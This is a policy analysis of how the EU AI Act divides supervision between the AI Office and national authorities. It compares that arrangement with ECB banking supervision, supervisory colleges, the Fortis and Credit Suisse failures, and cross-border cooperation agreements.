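Legislators made exceptions to the first group, mostly where a specialist national authority already exists. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys, and AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. They also supervise AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. In the final text, these exceptions do not apply to the second group.

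The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but not most of the organisations that use them. If an employer uses ChatGPT to choose between job applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer.

An acquisition can move a system from one supervisor to another. Suppose OpenAI bought a small company that sells a recruitment tool based on an OpenAI model. The tool would pass from national supervision to the AI Office, much as the MeDirect banks came under the ECB after Creditas bought them. But the AI Office cannot choose to take over supervision of a system, however badly a national authority handles it.

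The Commission already supervises large platforms under the DSA, so this arrangement gives it a second role, overseeing their AI systems. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, the platforms' DSA risk assessments and audits are the starting point for assessing those systems. But the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so officials may have to ask for documents that their colleagues already hold.

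### Requests and joint investigations

National authorities may be the first to hear about problems with a system that only the AI Office can supervise. A user in Lyon is more likely to complain to a French authority than to the Commission. Under the Omnibus, the authority can ask the AI Office to look into the matter if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. It has only two weeks to decide on a qualified alert from the scientific panel of 60 outside experts.

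National authorities can also ask the AI Office for help with systems they supervise themselves. An authority may be unable to finish an investigation because the problem originates in the general-purpose model a system is built on, and the model's provider won't share the necessary information. Under Article 75(3) of the AI Act, the authority can then request it from the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This may be national authorities' most useful link to the AI Office, because many products will depend on models that the product makers cannot examine.

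The AI Office must also pass reports of serious incidents to national authorities, send the authority in the company's country a copy of any request for information, and give notice before it removes a system from a national market. In return, national authorities must help it with inspections. The AI Office can refuse a national request if it gives reasons, but a national authority has no similar right to refuse the AI Office.

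Authorities from several countries can investigate together, with or without the Commission, if a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two member states. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities to help it supervise the systems within its competence. These teams could resemble the ECB's joint supervisory teams, but the national authority has to agree to each appointment, whereas the ECB can count on national staff.

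### The AI Board

The AI Board only advises and coordinates, as Marcelin notes, so its members do not vote on individual companies the way national supervisors vote on individual banks at the ECB.

The AI Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, shows how broad its work is. Ireland chaired it as holder of the Council's rotating presidency, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and enforcing the bans. They also discussed how to get industry to use more AI, how small companies could expand, and how to test driverless vehicles on public roads. These other subjects are useful to governments but leave less time for enforcement.

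The Board's members also approved new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years, starting with the meeting expected in March 2027. The rules do not give the Board the power to make decisions, but a chair who serves two years can follow up on problems better than one who rotates with the Council presidency every six months.

### Which countries have named their authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still provisional.

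The Commission's list somewhat understated countries' progress. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves certification bodies. Four of them (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) were missing from the Commission's list. Another twelve had made partial progress, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had appointed no authority.

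Germany followed on 29 July, when a law took effect making the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) responsible for market surveillance and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. At least ten countries had therefore named a market surveillance authority by law before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The number in December is probably higher, because several parliaments were considering bills in June.

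Sources disagree on whether Denmark has appointed its national authorities. The Future of Life Institute lists a Danish law that named three authorities from August 2025. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor. Both could be right if the law covered only the rules that applied in 2025.

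Most countries are dividing the work among authorities that already exist. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the 27 member states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. About two-thirds of these countries spread enforcement across sector authorities, and just over a quarter concentrate it in one main body. The classification is rough, because it includes bodies that governments had not formally appointed. It also lists the Netherlands as centralised, but the Future of Life Institute describes a Dutch bill that would involve ten authorities.

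Ireland has given its national role under the AI Act to 15 existing bodies, Italy to its cybersecurity agency and Lithuania to its communications regulator. Hungary chose its Minister for Enterprise Development. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, which is difficult for a minister whose job is to help companies grow. The ECB, by contrast, could build the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) on national bank supervisors with decades of experience.

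The Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that fail to appoint an authority. The delay has done limited harm so far, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. But the first bans have applied since February 2025, and nobody can enforce them against most providers in a country without an authority.

### One model in three products

Suppose that in early 2028 an American developer uses its general-purpose model in its own chatbot. A software company in Munich has built a recruitment tool on the same model, and a significant German bank has used the model to build a system that scores applicants for consumer loans. The supervisors would be as follows.

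| Object | Supervisor | What the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The model | AI Office | Documentation, copyright and, for a systemic-risk model, risk control |
| The developer's chatbot | AI Office | The AI Act's rules on systems, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine |
| The Munich company's recruitment tool | Federal Network Agency | The rules for high-risk systems |
| The bank's credit scoring | By default the national financial supervisor, BaFin | The rules for high-risk systems |
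| The bank as a whole | ECB, with BaFin staff on the joint team | Whether the bank is sound, including its credit and IT risks |

Suppose researchers discover that the model rates people with foreign-sounding names as less reliable. The Federal Network Agency can test the recruitment tool and order the Munich company to correct it. If the company cannot explain the fault because it did not develop the model, the agency can ask the AI Office for information. The agency may also receive complaints about the chatbot, but it has to pass them to the AI Office and may wait four months to hear whether the Office will act.

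The AI Office might find that the developer has done nothing illegal. Bias against some job applicants can make a recruitment tool unlawful without being large enough to count as a systemic risk at EU level. The Munich company would then have to correct the results itself or switch to another model, and every other company with a similar product would face the same problem. The AI Office could still help by telling all national authorities about the fault, so they would not each have to discover it.

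If a banking group used a faulty scoring system in Germany, Austria and Slovakia, a single joint supervisory team could examine it once for the whole group, and the ECB could order the same correction in all three countries. Under the AI Act, authorities in several countries investigating products with the same fault could work at different speeds and reach different conclusions. They can coordinate through the AI Board, but nobody can order them to.

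### Where the ECB's role ends inside a bank

The European Central Bank (2026) stated in an opinion on the draft Omnibus that it does not have to apply the AI Act when it supervises banks. It checks whether a scoring system predicts defaults well and whether the bank could cope if the system failed. The market surveillance authority decides whether the system breaches the AI Act.

Banks that follow certain banking rules automatically meet similar duties under the AI Act, which saves them from reporting everything twice. However, the ECB checks compliance with many of those banking rules but cannot pursue a breach of the AI Act. The authority that can pursue it may not know what the ECB has found.

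Information currently moves mainly from market surveillance authorities to the ECB. Authorities that supervise banks must tell the ECB about anything they find that may matter for its work. The ECB is under strict secrecy rules, and it believes the AI Act does not give it a sufficient legal basis to send its own findings back. In the example, ECB inspectors who noticed the bias in the bank's scores might be unable to share their report with the authority responsible for stopping it. That authority would have to repeat the investigation, and the bank would have to answer the same questions again.

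The ECB asked legislators to allow information sharing in both directions. The legislators adopted the Omnibus four months later without changing Article 74 or Article 78, the provisions that the ECB considered inadequate. This is a missed opportunity, because the change would have taken little effort and the ECB had already drafted the wording.

Sharing information would not prevent every conflict. The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital. Yet banking law requires a bank to use its internal models when it decides whom to lend to, so the two kinds of model are closely connected. If the market surveillance authority told a bank to stop using applicants' postcodes because they disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the ECB might then find that the bank's estimates of default had become less accurate. The ECB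 accepts that even good cooperation would not fully resolve such conflicts, partly because the two authorities will probably examine the models at different times.

A national authority may have both roles. The Dutch bill of April 2026 lists De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, as one of the ten authorities for AI. Its staff already work on the ECB's joint teams. They would follow an ECB coordinator when examining a bank's credit risk, but the ECB could not instruct the Dutch central bank on how to apply the AI Act to the same bank.

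### Are central supervisors stricter?

The best evidence that central and local supervisors apply the same rules differently comes from the United States. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and co-authors, studies banks licensed by individual states. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of these banks on a schedule set in advance, so the paper can compare the ratings each gave the same bank without the risk that federal supervisors had chosen the weaker banks.

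Federal and state supervisors rated banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors reversed some of these downgrades at the next examination. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervisors. Where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received.

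State supervisors seem to have been lenient mainly because they gave more weight to the local economy, and partly because they had fewer resources. The researchers found no evidence that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The comparison of ratings is very convincing because the schedule was fixed. The evidence for a link with bank failures is weaker, since lenient states may have differed from strict ones in other ways.

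*Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, studies the SSM itself. It compares banks that had moved to ECB supervision with banks that had stayed with a national supervisor, where both had lent to the same company. Because the borrower was the same, differences between borrowers could not explain any difference in how much capital the banks held against these loans.

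One study found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital for the same borrower than banks under national supervisors. For example, a €10 million loan with a risk weight of 50% requires €400,000 of capital at the general minimum of 8%. If the supervisor makes the bank raise the risk weight to 60%, the bank needs €480,000. National supervisors had treated larger banks more favourably, and the ECB largely ended this.

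Central supervision also had drawbacks. The risk models of banks supervised by the ECB became less informative about borrowers, which suggests that the ECB knew less about local conditions than national supervisors had. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not directly supervise. Companies that depended on the more strictly supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment. Stricter supervision may still have been worthwhile if it prevented expensive bank failures, but the study does not establish whether it was.

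Both studies give some reason to expect national AI authorities to be lenient with local companies, especially when jobs are at stake. Marcelin reports that researchers also expect uneven enforcement under the AI Act because so much of it remains with the member states. Nobody can test this yet, since the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Commission may not be stricter either, because it also wants European AI companies to succeed.

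### The case for national authorities

Local knowledge matters less in supervising a model than in supervising a bank, because a developer usually offers the same model in every country. If 27 authorities each tested it for its ability to help with cyberattacks, they would mostly repeat one another's work. The Commission's exclusive competence over models therefore makes sense.

Even so, a model can behave differently in different languages. A filter that blocks dangerous requests in English may miss them in Estonian, and a small team in Brussels could easily overlook this. National authorities would probably hear about it from users before the AI Office did.

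The case for national supervision is much stronger for finished products. To judge a recruitment tool, an official needs to know how employers in that country hire, what its labour law allows and which groups face discrimination there. A medicines agency already understands hospitals, and a financial supervisor understands lending. This is a good reason to spread the work across sector authorities, as most countries are doing.

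National authorities need people who understand AI, and such people are scarce. Ireland would struggle to find a strong technical team for each of its 15 authorities. Smaller countries can ask the scientific panel for help, and under the Omnibus they pay its experts no more than the Commission does. They could also pool their specialists in joint investigations. The ECB handles the same shortage by lending its specialists to its joint supervisory teams.

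## How do supervisory colleges work, and where have they failed?

The members of an EU supervisory college share information about a cross-border bank and must try to agree every year on how much capital it and its subsidiaries need. Colleges work fairly well while a bank is healthy, but they have much less influence when it is failing and governments have only days to decide who will bear the losses.

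### One bank, several supervisors

A large bank is legally a group of companies, though its customers see one business. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, and the host country licenses and supervises it. A branch is only an office of the foreign bank, so the home supervisor is mainly responsible for it.

Suppose a bank has its head office in one country and a subsidiary in another. The host supervisor can examine the subsidiary's loans, but cannot tell whether the parent is strong enough to help if many of them go bad. The home supervisor has the whole group's accounts, but may not know why borrowers in the host country have started to pay late.

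In a crisis, the interests of the home and host supervisors diverge. If the parent runs short of cash, the home supervisor would like the subsidiary to lend it some. The host supervisor would rather keep the money in the country so that the subsidiary can repay local depositors, which is known as ring-fencing. Each is protecting the people it answers to, but if every host ring-fences its subsidiary, the parent may fail even though the group as a whole had enough money.

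Home and host supervisors may also differ in how much they care about a subsidiary. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the banking market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its business there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet, according to Beck (2025), an economist at the European University Institute. The subsidiary's failure could have caused a national crisis, but UniCredit's home supervisors had little reason to spend time on the subsidiary.

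A home supervisor may also wait too long to intervene if the losses would fall mainly on foreigners. Beck and two co-authors studied when authorities stepped in at troubled banks during the financial crisis, using the price of insurance against a bank's default to measure how weak it had become by then. Authorities intervened later at banks with more foreign assets and deposits, and earlier at banks with more foreign shareholders. Supervisors who count only domestic costs would be expected to act this way, since shareholders gain if a weak bank survives, while depositors and borrowers suffer if it fails.

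### Who belongs to an EU college

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive (European Union, 2013) sets the basic rules for colleges. Under Article 116, the consolidating supervisor, which supervises the group as a whole, sets up and chairs the college. Article 51 extends this to banks that operate in other EU countries only through branches, if at least one branch is significant. A host supervisor can ask for a branch to be considered significant, for example because it holds more than 2% of the country's deposits. If the authorities cannot agree within two months, the host has another two months to decide alone.

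Two more detailed regulations entered into force on 28 August 2025, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025), and replaced a pair from 2016. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) covers membership and the exchange of information. According to its preamble, one reason for the change was that colleges were still too weak at regularly sharing early warning signs and at working with the authorities that fight money laundering or deal with failing banks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) covers meetings and procedures.

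A college's members are the supervisors of the banking group's subsidiaries and significant branches in the EU, some central banks, and the European Banking Authority (EBA). Other authorities can attend as observers, including supervisors from outside the EU whose secrecy rules are as strict as the EU's. Observers may attend only the parts of a meeting to which the chair invites them.

In most colleges, the chair must invite a non-EU supervisor if the local business is important to the group, and it must hold more than 1% of the group's assets to qualify. The test does not measure the bank's importance to the host country. On the 2017 figures, UniCredit's Bosnian supervisors would have had no right to an invitation, although the chair could still have invited them. Within the EU, the supervisor of even a tiny subsidiary is entitled to be a member.

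A written arrangement between the members specifies what information they share, how often, through which secure channels, and what they will do in an emergency. The chair keeps a list of telephone numbers for nights and weekends. A college meets at least once a year unless all its members agree on a different frequency. The people who attend should, as far as possible, have the power to make commitments on behalf of their authorities.

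Between meetings, college members exchange figures on capital, liquidity, bad loans, funding, profits and risk concentration. A supervisor must also share, without being asked, any information that could materially change another supervisor's view of a bank's soundness. If it withholds such information, the other supervisor can complain to the EBA under Article 117.

### How the members decide on capital

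Suppose the bank in Vienna from the earlier example buys a Czech bank. Czechia is in the EU but outside the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), so the ECB supervises the group and the Czech National Bank supervises the new subsidiary. Article 113 of the directive requires the two authorities to do everything in their power to reach a joint decision on capital:

1. **Review.** Each authority carries out its own yearly review and shares the results, including relevant findings from inspections.
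2. **Shared risk assessment.** The ECB combines these results in a report on the whole group. If it sends the report on 1 July, the authorities have four months to agree, until 1 November.
3. **Negotiation.** The ECB suggests that the Czech subsidiary should hold 2 percentage points of extra capital, but the Czech National Bank wants 3. If the subsidiary has risk-weighted assets of €10 billion, they disagree about €100 million.
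4. **Joint decision.** If they settle on a figure, they explain it in a document that the ECB gives to the parent bank. The decision binds both authorities, and they update it every year.
5. **No agreement.** If they miss the deadline, the ECB sets the requirement for the group and the Czech National Bank sets the one for the subsidiary. Each must consider the other's views and give full reasons.
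6. **Mediation.** Before 1 November, either authority can refer the dispute to the EBA. Both must then postpone their decisions. The EBA has one month to settle the matter, and they have to follow its ruling.

The authorities use the same procedure for measures on liquidity. The Commission set out the steps in more detail in a separate regulation, *conditions of application of the joint decision process for institution-specific prudential requirements* (2014). The 2025 regulations replaced the two from 2016 but not this one.

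The fallback in step 5 weakens the pressure to compromise. The Czech National Bank knows that it can impose its 3 percentage points if the talks fail, so it has little reason to accept 2. The possibility of mediation adds to that pressure, because neither authority can be sure how the EBA would rule. The two authorities can also ask the EBA for advice first. They do not have to follow it, but must explain any significant departure.

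An EU college can therefore make a binding decision about one bank as well as exchange information. But these decisions cover capital and liquidity in normal times. Its members keep their own legal powers, and none can order another to inspect a subsidiary or let money leave the country.

### The EBA's latest assessment

The EBA followed six colleges closely in 2025 and attended nine of their meetings. In *Supervisory Convergence* (June 2026), it judged cooperation to be good overall. Members shared early warning signs such as rising bad loans, the documents behind their decisions were clear and complete, and most colleges let bank managers present their plans and answer questions.

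Most of the weaknesses concerned the balance between home and host supervisors. The consolidating supervisor sometimes provided most of the information and asked most of the critical questions, while host supervisors stayed fairly passive. Some members received documents only shortly before a meeting. Colleges still tended to discuss the group one company at a time, which leaves less room to discuss risks that build up across several subsidiaries. Some colleges agreed on parts of their capital decisions mainly in writing, with little debate about the numbers.

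That last habit may be harmless, since supervisors who already agree on a figure do not need to discuss it in a meeting. It would be more worrying if hosts stayed silent because they expected the home supervisor to get its way. The EBA's report does not show which explanation is right.

The EBA chose the six colleges partly for their variety and partly because it expected some to have room for improvement, so they may not be typical. The EBA is also a member of the colleges it assesses, and comments on and signs their written arrangements, so it is well informed about them but not detached. It praised some other colleges for telling all members about planned inspections and inviting them to meetings with the bank during the year. Both practices would make a college more like a joint supervisory team.

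### Colleges under the Basel principles

Outside the EU, colleges have no comparable legal basis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) sets out principles that supervisors can adapt to each bank. It defines a college broadly, as continuing relationships that include emails and telephone calls as well as meetings. The members have no deadline for reaching a common decision, and no mediator can impose a decision on them. A host supervisor that disagrees with the home supervisor can try to persuade it or use its own powers over the local subsidiary.

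Under these principles, the home supervisor decides who takes part. Supervisors tend to share less when more people are in the room, so many home supervisors run a small "core" college for the authorities that oversee the most important parts of the bank and a larger "universal" college for the others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says that home supervisors should explain their criteria to any host supervisor they leave out and consider other ways of keeping it informed. Anyone designing a college for AI developers would face the same trade-off between including more authorities and getting them to share more.

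The largest global banks also have crisis management groups, which prepare for a bank's failure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, has expected home authorities to run these groups since 2011. The groups include supervisors, central banks, finance ministries and resolution authorities, which take over failing banks and handle them outside ordinary bankruptcy. Each group plans who would do what and checks whether laws in different countries would obstruct the plan, but it cannot compel a government to follow it.

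| | EU college | College under the Basel principles | Crisis management group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | EU law | Non-binding international principles | International standards and agreements for each bank |
| Main work | Shared risk assessment, capital and liquidity | Exchange of information, coordination | Planning for a bank's failure |
| Who chooses the members | EU law for the members, the chair for some observers | Home supervisor | Home authorities, with the most important hosts |
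| Joint decisions | Yes, within four months | Usually none | None that bind a government in a crisis |
| If members disagree | Each decides for its own part, unless the EBA settles the dispute | Each uses its own powers | Each uses its own powers |

### What the SSM replaced

Before it bought the Czech bank, the Vienna group had subsidiaries only in Slovakia and Slovenia. Both countries are in the SSM, so the ECB supervised every bank in the group and no longer needed a college to agree on capital. The joint supervisory team handled what the Austrian, Slovak and Slovenian authorities would once have negotiated. If the national authorities disagreed, the ECB could decide, whereas in a college each could have set its own requirement.

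Once the group buys the Czech bank, it has a college again. The ECB chairs it, the Czech National Bank becomes a member, and the national supervisors from the three euro area countries can attend as observers. If the group later bought a bank in Serbia, the Serbian central bank might join as an observer too. The ECB also has bilateral agreements with authorities outside the EU. Six EU countries are outside the SSM (Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden), and several of their largest banks belong to euro area groups.

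Some colleges still operate inside the euro area. A small cross-border group may have a different national supervisor in each country. Supervision against money laundering is also still largely national, so the authorities responsible meet in their own colleges. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA fifth and final report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges*, the EBA found that these colleges exchanged information effectively but had made only limited progress in discussing joint responses to shared risks, and did not always concentrate their resources on the most important banks. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has overseen them since January 2026.

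### Fortis, 2008

Fortis was a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group with a large bank in Luxembourg. In 2007 it joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and its share cost about €24 billion. When markets worsened in 2008, investors doubted that Fortis could afford the purchase, and customers and other banks began to withdraw their money.

On 28 September 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, which had operated across borders for almost two decades. Each would pay for the bank in its own country. The joint rescue lasted less than a week before the group was split along national lines. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Belgium then took over the rest of the bank and arranged to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

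A working group of the Basel Committee examined the case in a 2010 report on how authorities had dealt with failing cross-border banks. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had known each other and shared information for years, but they interpreted the available information differently and disagreed about how urgent the situation was. The working group attributed the split to national laws and responsibilities, which led each authority to look for a national solution to an international bank's problems.

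Colleges mainly help supervisors share information, and a lack of information was not the main problem at Fortis. Better meetings might have brought the two supervisors' assessments closer together before September, but they would not have settled how much Dutch taxpayers should pay for a group supervised mainly from Brussels. The EU had not yet made colleges compulsory, so Fortis is a better test of close voluntary cooperation than of today's rules. But today's rules give supervisors up to four months to reach a joint decision on capital, and the governments had only a weekend to act on Fortis.

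The euro area eventually stopped relying on colleges for such banks. Today the ECB would supervise all of Fortis's banks in the three countries, and the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, would prepare for their failure. The Vienna group with its Czech subsidiary could still split as Fortis did, because Czechia belongs to neither arrangement.

### Credit Suisse, 2023

Credit Suisse was much better prepared. It was one of the world's 30 or so most important banks, and Swiss, British and American authorities had spent years planning for its failure. Under their plan, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, would have cancelled the parent company's shares and turned tens of billions of francs of its bonds into new capital. The subsidiaries in London and New York would have stayed open, so their supervisors would not have needed to seize them.

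In March 2023 customers withdrew money from Credit Suisse so quickly that the authorities had to act over a weekend. On 19 March the Swiss government announced that UBS would take over the bank for 3 billion francs. It used emergency law to bypass a shareholder vote and to guarantee part of the central bank's lending. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, but left untouched the much larger amount that the resolution plan would have converted into shares. The government feared that applying the plan to such a large bank for the first time could set off a wider crisis.

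The FSB reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that the plan had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative, even though they preferred the takeover. It also found that lawyers still had to clarify how converting bonds would comply with securities law in other countries, especially the United States, and that the home authorities needed better contact with hosts outside the core group. Either problem could have delayed the plan during the crisis.

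Nobody can know whether the plan would have worked. The FSB wrote the international standards for such plans, so it had some reason to defend them, and the Swiss government had a reason to defend its choice. The case does show that the home country remains free to reject a cross-border plan, since the British and American authorities could prepare with FINMA but could not make Switzerland use the plan.

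Cross-border cooperation was probably not the weakest part of the system. In December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed the bank's own managers above all, but it also criticised how the Swiss authorities had shared information with one another. In a 2023 review of its own work, FINMA argued that it needed stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. A host supervisor in a college depends on the home supervisor to act on what it knows, so sharing information cannot make up for a home supervisor that acts too late or lacks the necessary powers.

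### When supervisors cooperate

Individual bank failures reveal little about the colleges that prevented trouble, so researchers also need data on banks that never failed. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) covers supervisory agreements among 93 countries, which form 4,278 possible pairs. By 2013, only 522 pairs, or 12%, had an agreement. The paper gives the type of agreement for 441 of them. A college was the closest form of cooperation for 220 pairs. Another 142 had only a memorandum on sharing information and inspections, 51 had one on managing crises, and 28 had a common supervisor.

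The pattern largely fits economic theory. Countries gain more from cooperating if one country's bank failures would hurt the other, for example because they share a large bank or a currency. They gain less if their legal systems or political preferences differ, since a common policy may suit neither. Beck and colleagues found that pairs of countries with stronger financial links were more likely to cooperate and did so more closely, while pairs that differed more were less likely to cooperate. This helps explain why euro area countries accepted a common supervisor while most other neighbours rely on colleges and memoranda. It also implies that closer cooperation is not always worthwhile.

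### Does cooperation make banks safer?

To measure the effect on banks, the same researchers followed 197 banking groups from 1995 to 2013. For each group, they calculated the share of its foreign subsidiaries, weighted by assets, whose supervisors had an agreement with the home supervisor. They compared this share with the group's Z-score, a common measure of how far a bank is from insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

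For example, a bank might earn 1% on its assets, have equity worth 9% of them, and have a return with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Its Z-score would be (1 + 9) ÷ 0.5 = 20, which means its return would have to fall 20 standard deviations below normal to use up its equity. A higher score therefore means a safer bank.

When the share of subsidiaries covered by agreements rose by about 45 percentage points, the Z-score rose by 24%, which would take the bank in the example from 20 to almost 25. The improvement came from steadier profits, while capital and average returns did not change significantly. That makes sense, because international rules already cover capital, but a supervisor abroad can hardly judge the quality of a subsidiary's loans without help from the host country's supervisor.

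The Z-score rose by 53% in the smaller half of the banks sampled, but cooperation had no clear effect in the larger half. Beck and colleagues suspect that the biggest groups are too complex for cooperation to help much, or that they expect governments to rescue them. Fortis and Credit Suisse would both belong in the larger half.

The link does not prove that agreements make banks safer, because supervisors might cooperate more where banks are already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers used countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Countries that vote alike are more likely to sign supervisory agreements, and a bank can hardly influence those votes. The link remained, but the researchers do not call it conclusive. Their main measure also treats a simple memorandum and a common supervisor alike, so the study cannot determine how much of the benefit comes from colleges.

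Studies of the SSM suggest something similar. One that Beck summarises used data on individual loans and found that banks supervised by the ECB lent less to very risky companies and more to companies that had kept up with their payments.

### Moving risk to countries outside the agreement

Cooperation between supervisors can also push risk into countries outside their agreement. *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva and Wagner, 2025) examined 268 agreements and found that they rarely cover all the countries in which a large bank operates. When supervisors in some of these countries began to cooperate, banks moved lending and risk to subsidiaries in the others. On average, this distorted a country's foreign lending by 21%.

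Suppose a bank has subsidiaries in three countries, and two of the host supervisors sign agreements with the home supervisor. The bank may then make its riskier loans through the third subsidiary, whose supervisor does not share information with the others. The home supervisor will see a safer bank in two countries and may miss the change in the third. This could be one reason cooperation did not make the largest banks safer, since they have the most countries to which they can move risky lending. Beck reports that banks moved less lending to countries with stricter supervision, and to countries whose supervisors also had agreements with the group's other supervisors.

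The additional lending is not always harmful. *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) found that when a banking group had fewer chances to take risks elsewhere, its subsidiaries offered companies better loan terms. Beck adds that the loans went mostly to sound companies that the bank already knew, and that these companies invested more and earned higher profits. A country outside the agreements may therefore gain useful credit while its banks become riskier. Its supervisor may be the last to learn of the risk because it is not in the college.

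## How do the ECB and the AI Office work with supervisors outside the EU?

The ECB exchanges confidential information with foreign bank supervisors under written agreements. A large foreign bank in the euro area usually has a home supervisor with powers similar to the ECB's. The AI Office discusses rules and test methods with foreign governments, but the Commission has not announced any agreement to share AI companies' confidential information with them. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no authority has powers over general-purpose models comparable to the AI Office's.

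### The ECB's agreements with foreign supervisors

Article 8 of Regulation 1024/2013 lets the ECB make "administrative arrangements" with supervisors, international organisations and governments outside the EU. The ECB has to coordinate with the EBA, and the arrangements cannot create legal obligations for the EU or its member states. The ECB can therefore sign a memorandum of understanding without waiting for governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty. If a foreign authority breaks a memorandum, the ECB can stop sharing information with it but cannot take it to court.

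Under Article 55 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a foreign authority may receive confidential information only if its secrecy rules are at least equivalent to the EU's, and only for its supervisory tasks. If the information came from another EU country, the authority that supplied it must agree. The EBA assesses foreign authorities' secrecy rules and publishes the results, so each EU supervisor does not have to assess them itself.

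If the ECB warns the US Federal Reserve that a German bank has understated the losses at its New York branch, the Federal Reserve may use the warning to supervise the branch but is not allowed to pass it to American trade negotiators.

The ECB has memoranda with authorities in Britain, the United States and other countries where euro area banks do business. The details vary, but a typical memorandum covers:

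- answers to each other's questions about a bank, its owners and its managers;
- warnings about serious problems, without waiting for a question;
- visits to, and inspections of, a bank's offices in the other country, after notice to the local supervisor;
- contacts in an emergency.

Some memoranda are narrower. In August 2021 the ECB and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, signed one about euro area banks that deal in certain derivatives in the United States.

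The ECB needs American consent to inspect a bank in New York, because it cannot call on the police there to enforce entry. It can order a parent bank in the euro area to hand over its subsidiary's records, but these orders do not cover everything. The Federal Reserve's examination reports legally belong to the Federal Reserve, and a bank may not give them to a foreign supervisor without permission. The ECB therefore needs a direct agreement with the Federal Reserve, even if the bank is cooperative.

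### Banks that moved business from London

Until the end of 2020, a bank with a British licence could serve customers throughout the EU. When Britain left the single market, American, British, Swiss and Japanese banks set up or expanded subsidiaries in cities such as Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin. A memorandum between the ECB and the two British supervisors, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority, took effect on 1 January 2021.

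The ECB worried that some of these subsidiaries would be little more than letterboxes, passing their business on to London. Suppose a French manufacturer buys protection against rising interest rates from a bank's Frankfurt subsidiary. The subsidiary immediately makes a mirror-image contract with the group's London company. If rates rise and the subsidiary owes the customer €5 million, the London company owes the subsidiary the same amount. The subsidiary seems to carry almost no market risk, but it can only pay the customer comfortably if the London company pays. In a crisis, the British authorities might want to keep that money in Britain.

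The ECB examined 264 trading desks at these banks and reported in 2022 that about 70% passed on their risk in this way. It considered 56 desks important enough to require action, such as moving senior traders and risk managers to the euro area. The ECB could order these changes without British help because the subsidiaries are euro area banks under its direct supervision.

The ECB needs the PRA for other things, because only the PRA can examine the London company in detail and judge whether it could pay in a crisis. The PRA, in turn, can learn only from the ECB how much the Frankfurt subsidiary would claim. The memorandum lets them combine this information. It does not settle where the traders and the capital should be. Both supervisors would like to have them within reach, and the ECB used its own powers on that question.

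EU law also makes foreign banking groups easier to supervise. If a group from outside the EU has at least €40 billion of assets and two or more banks or investment firms in the EU, it must normally put those banks and firms under an EU parent company. The ECB can then supervise one company with its own capital and managers, while the home supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve, supervises the whole group.

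### What the AI Office does abroad

According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Office represents the Commission in discussions on AI at the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the international network of AI safety institutes. Officials compare rules, definitions and test methods, and promote the EU's approach. This work is closer to diplomacy than to the ECB's exchanges about particular banks.

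Discussing an individual company with supervisors outside the EU is harder. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" only if the exchange is necessary, complies with international and trade agreements, and is covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. "Adequate" sounds less strict than the banking standard of "at least equivalent", but no court has yet compared the two.

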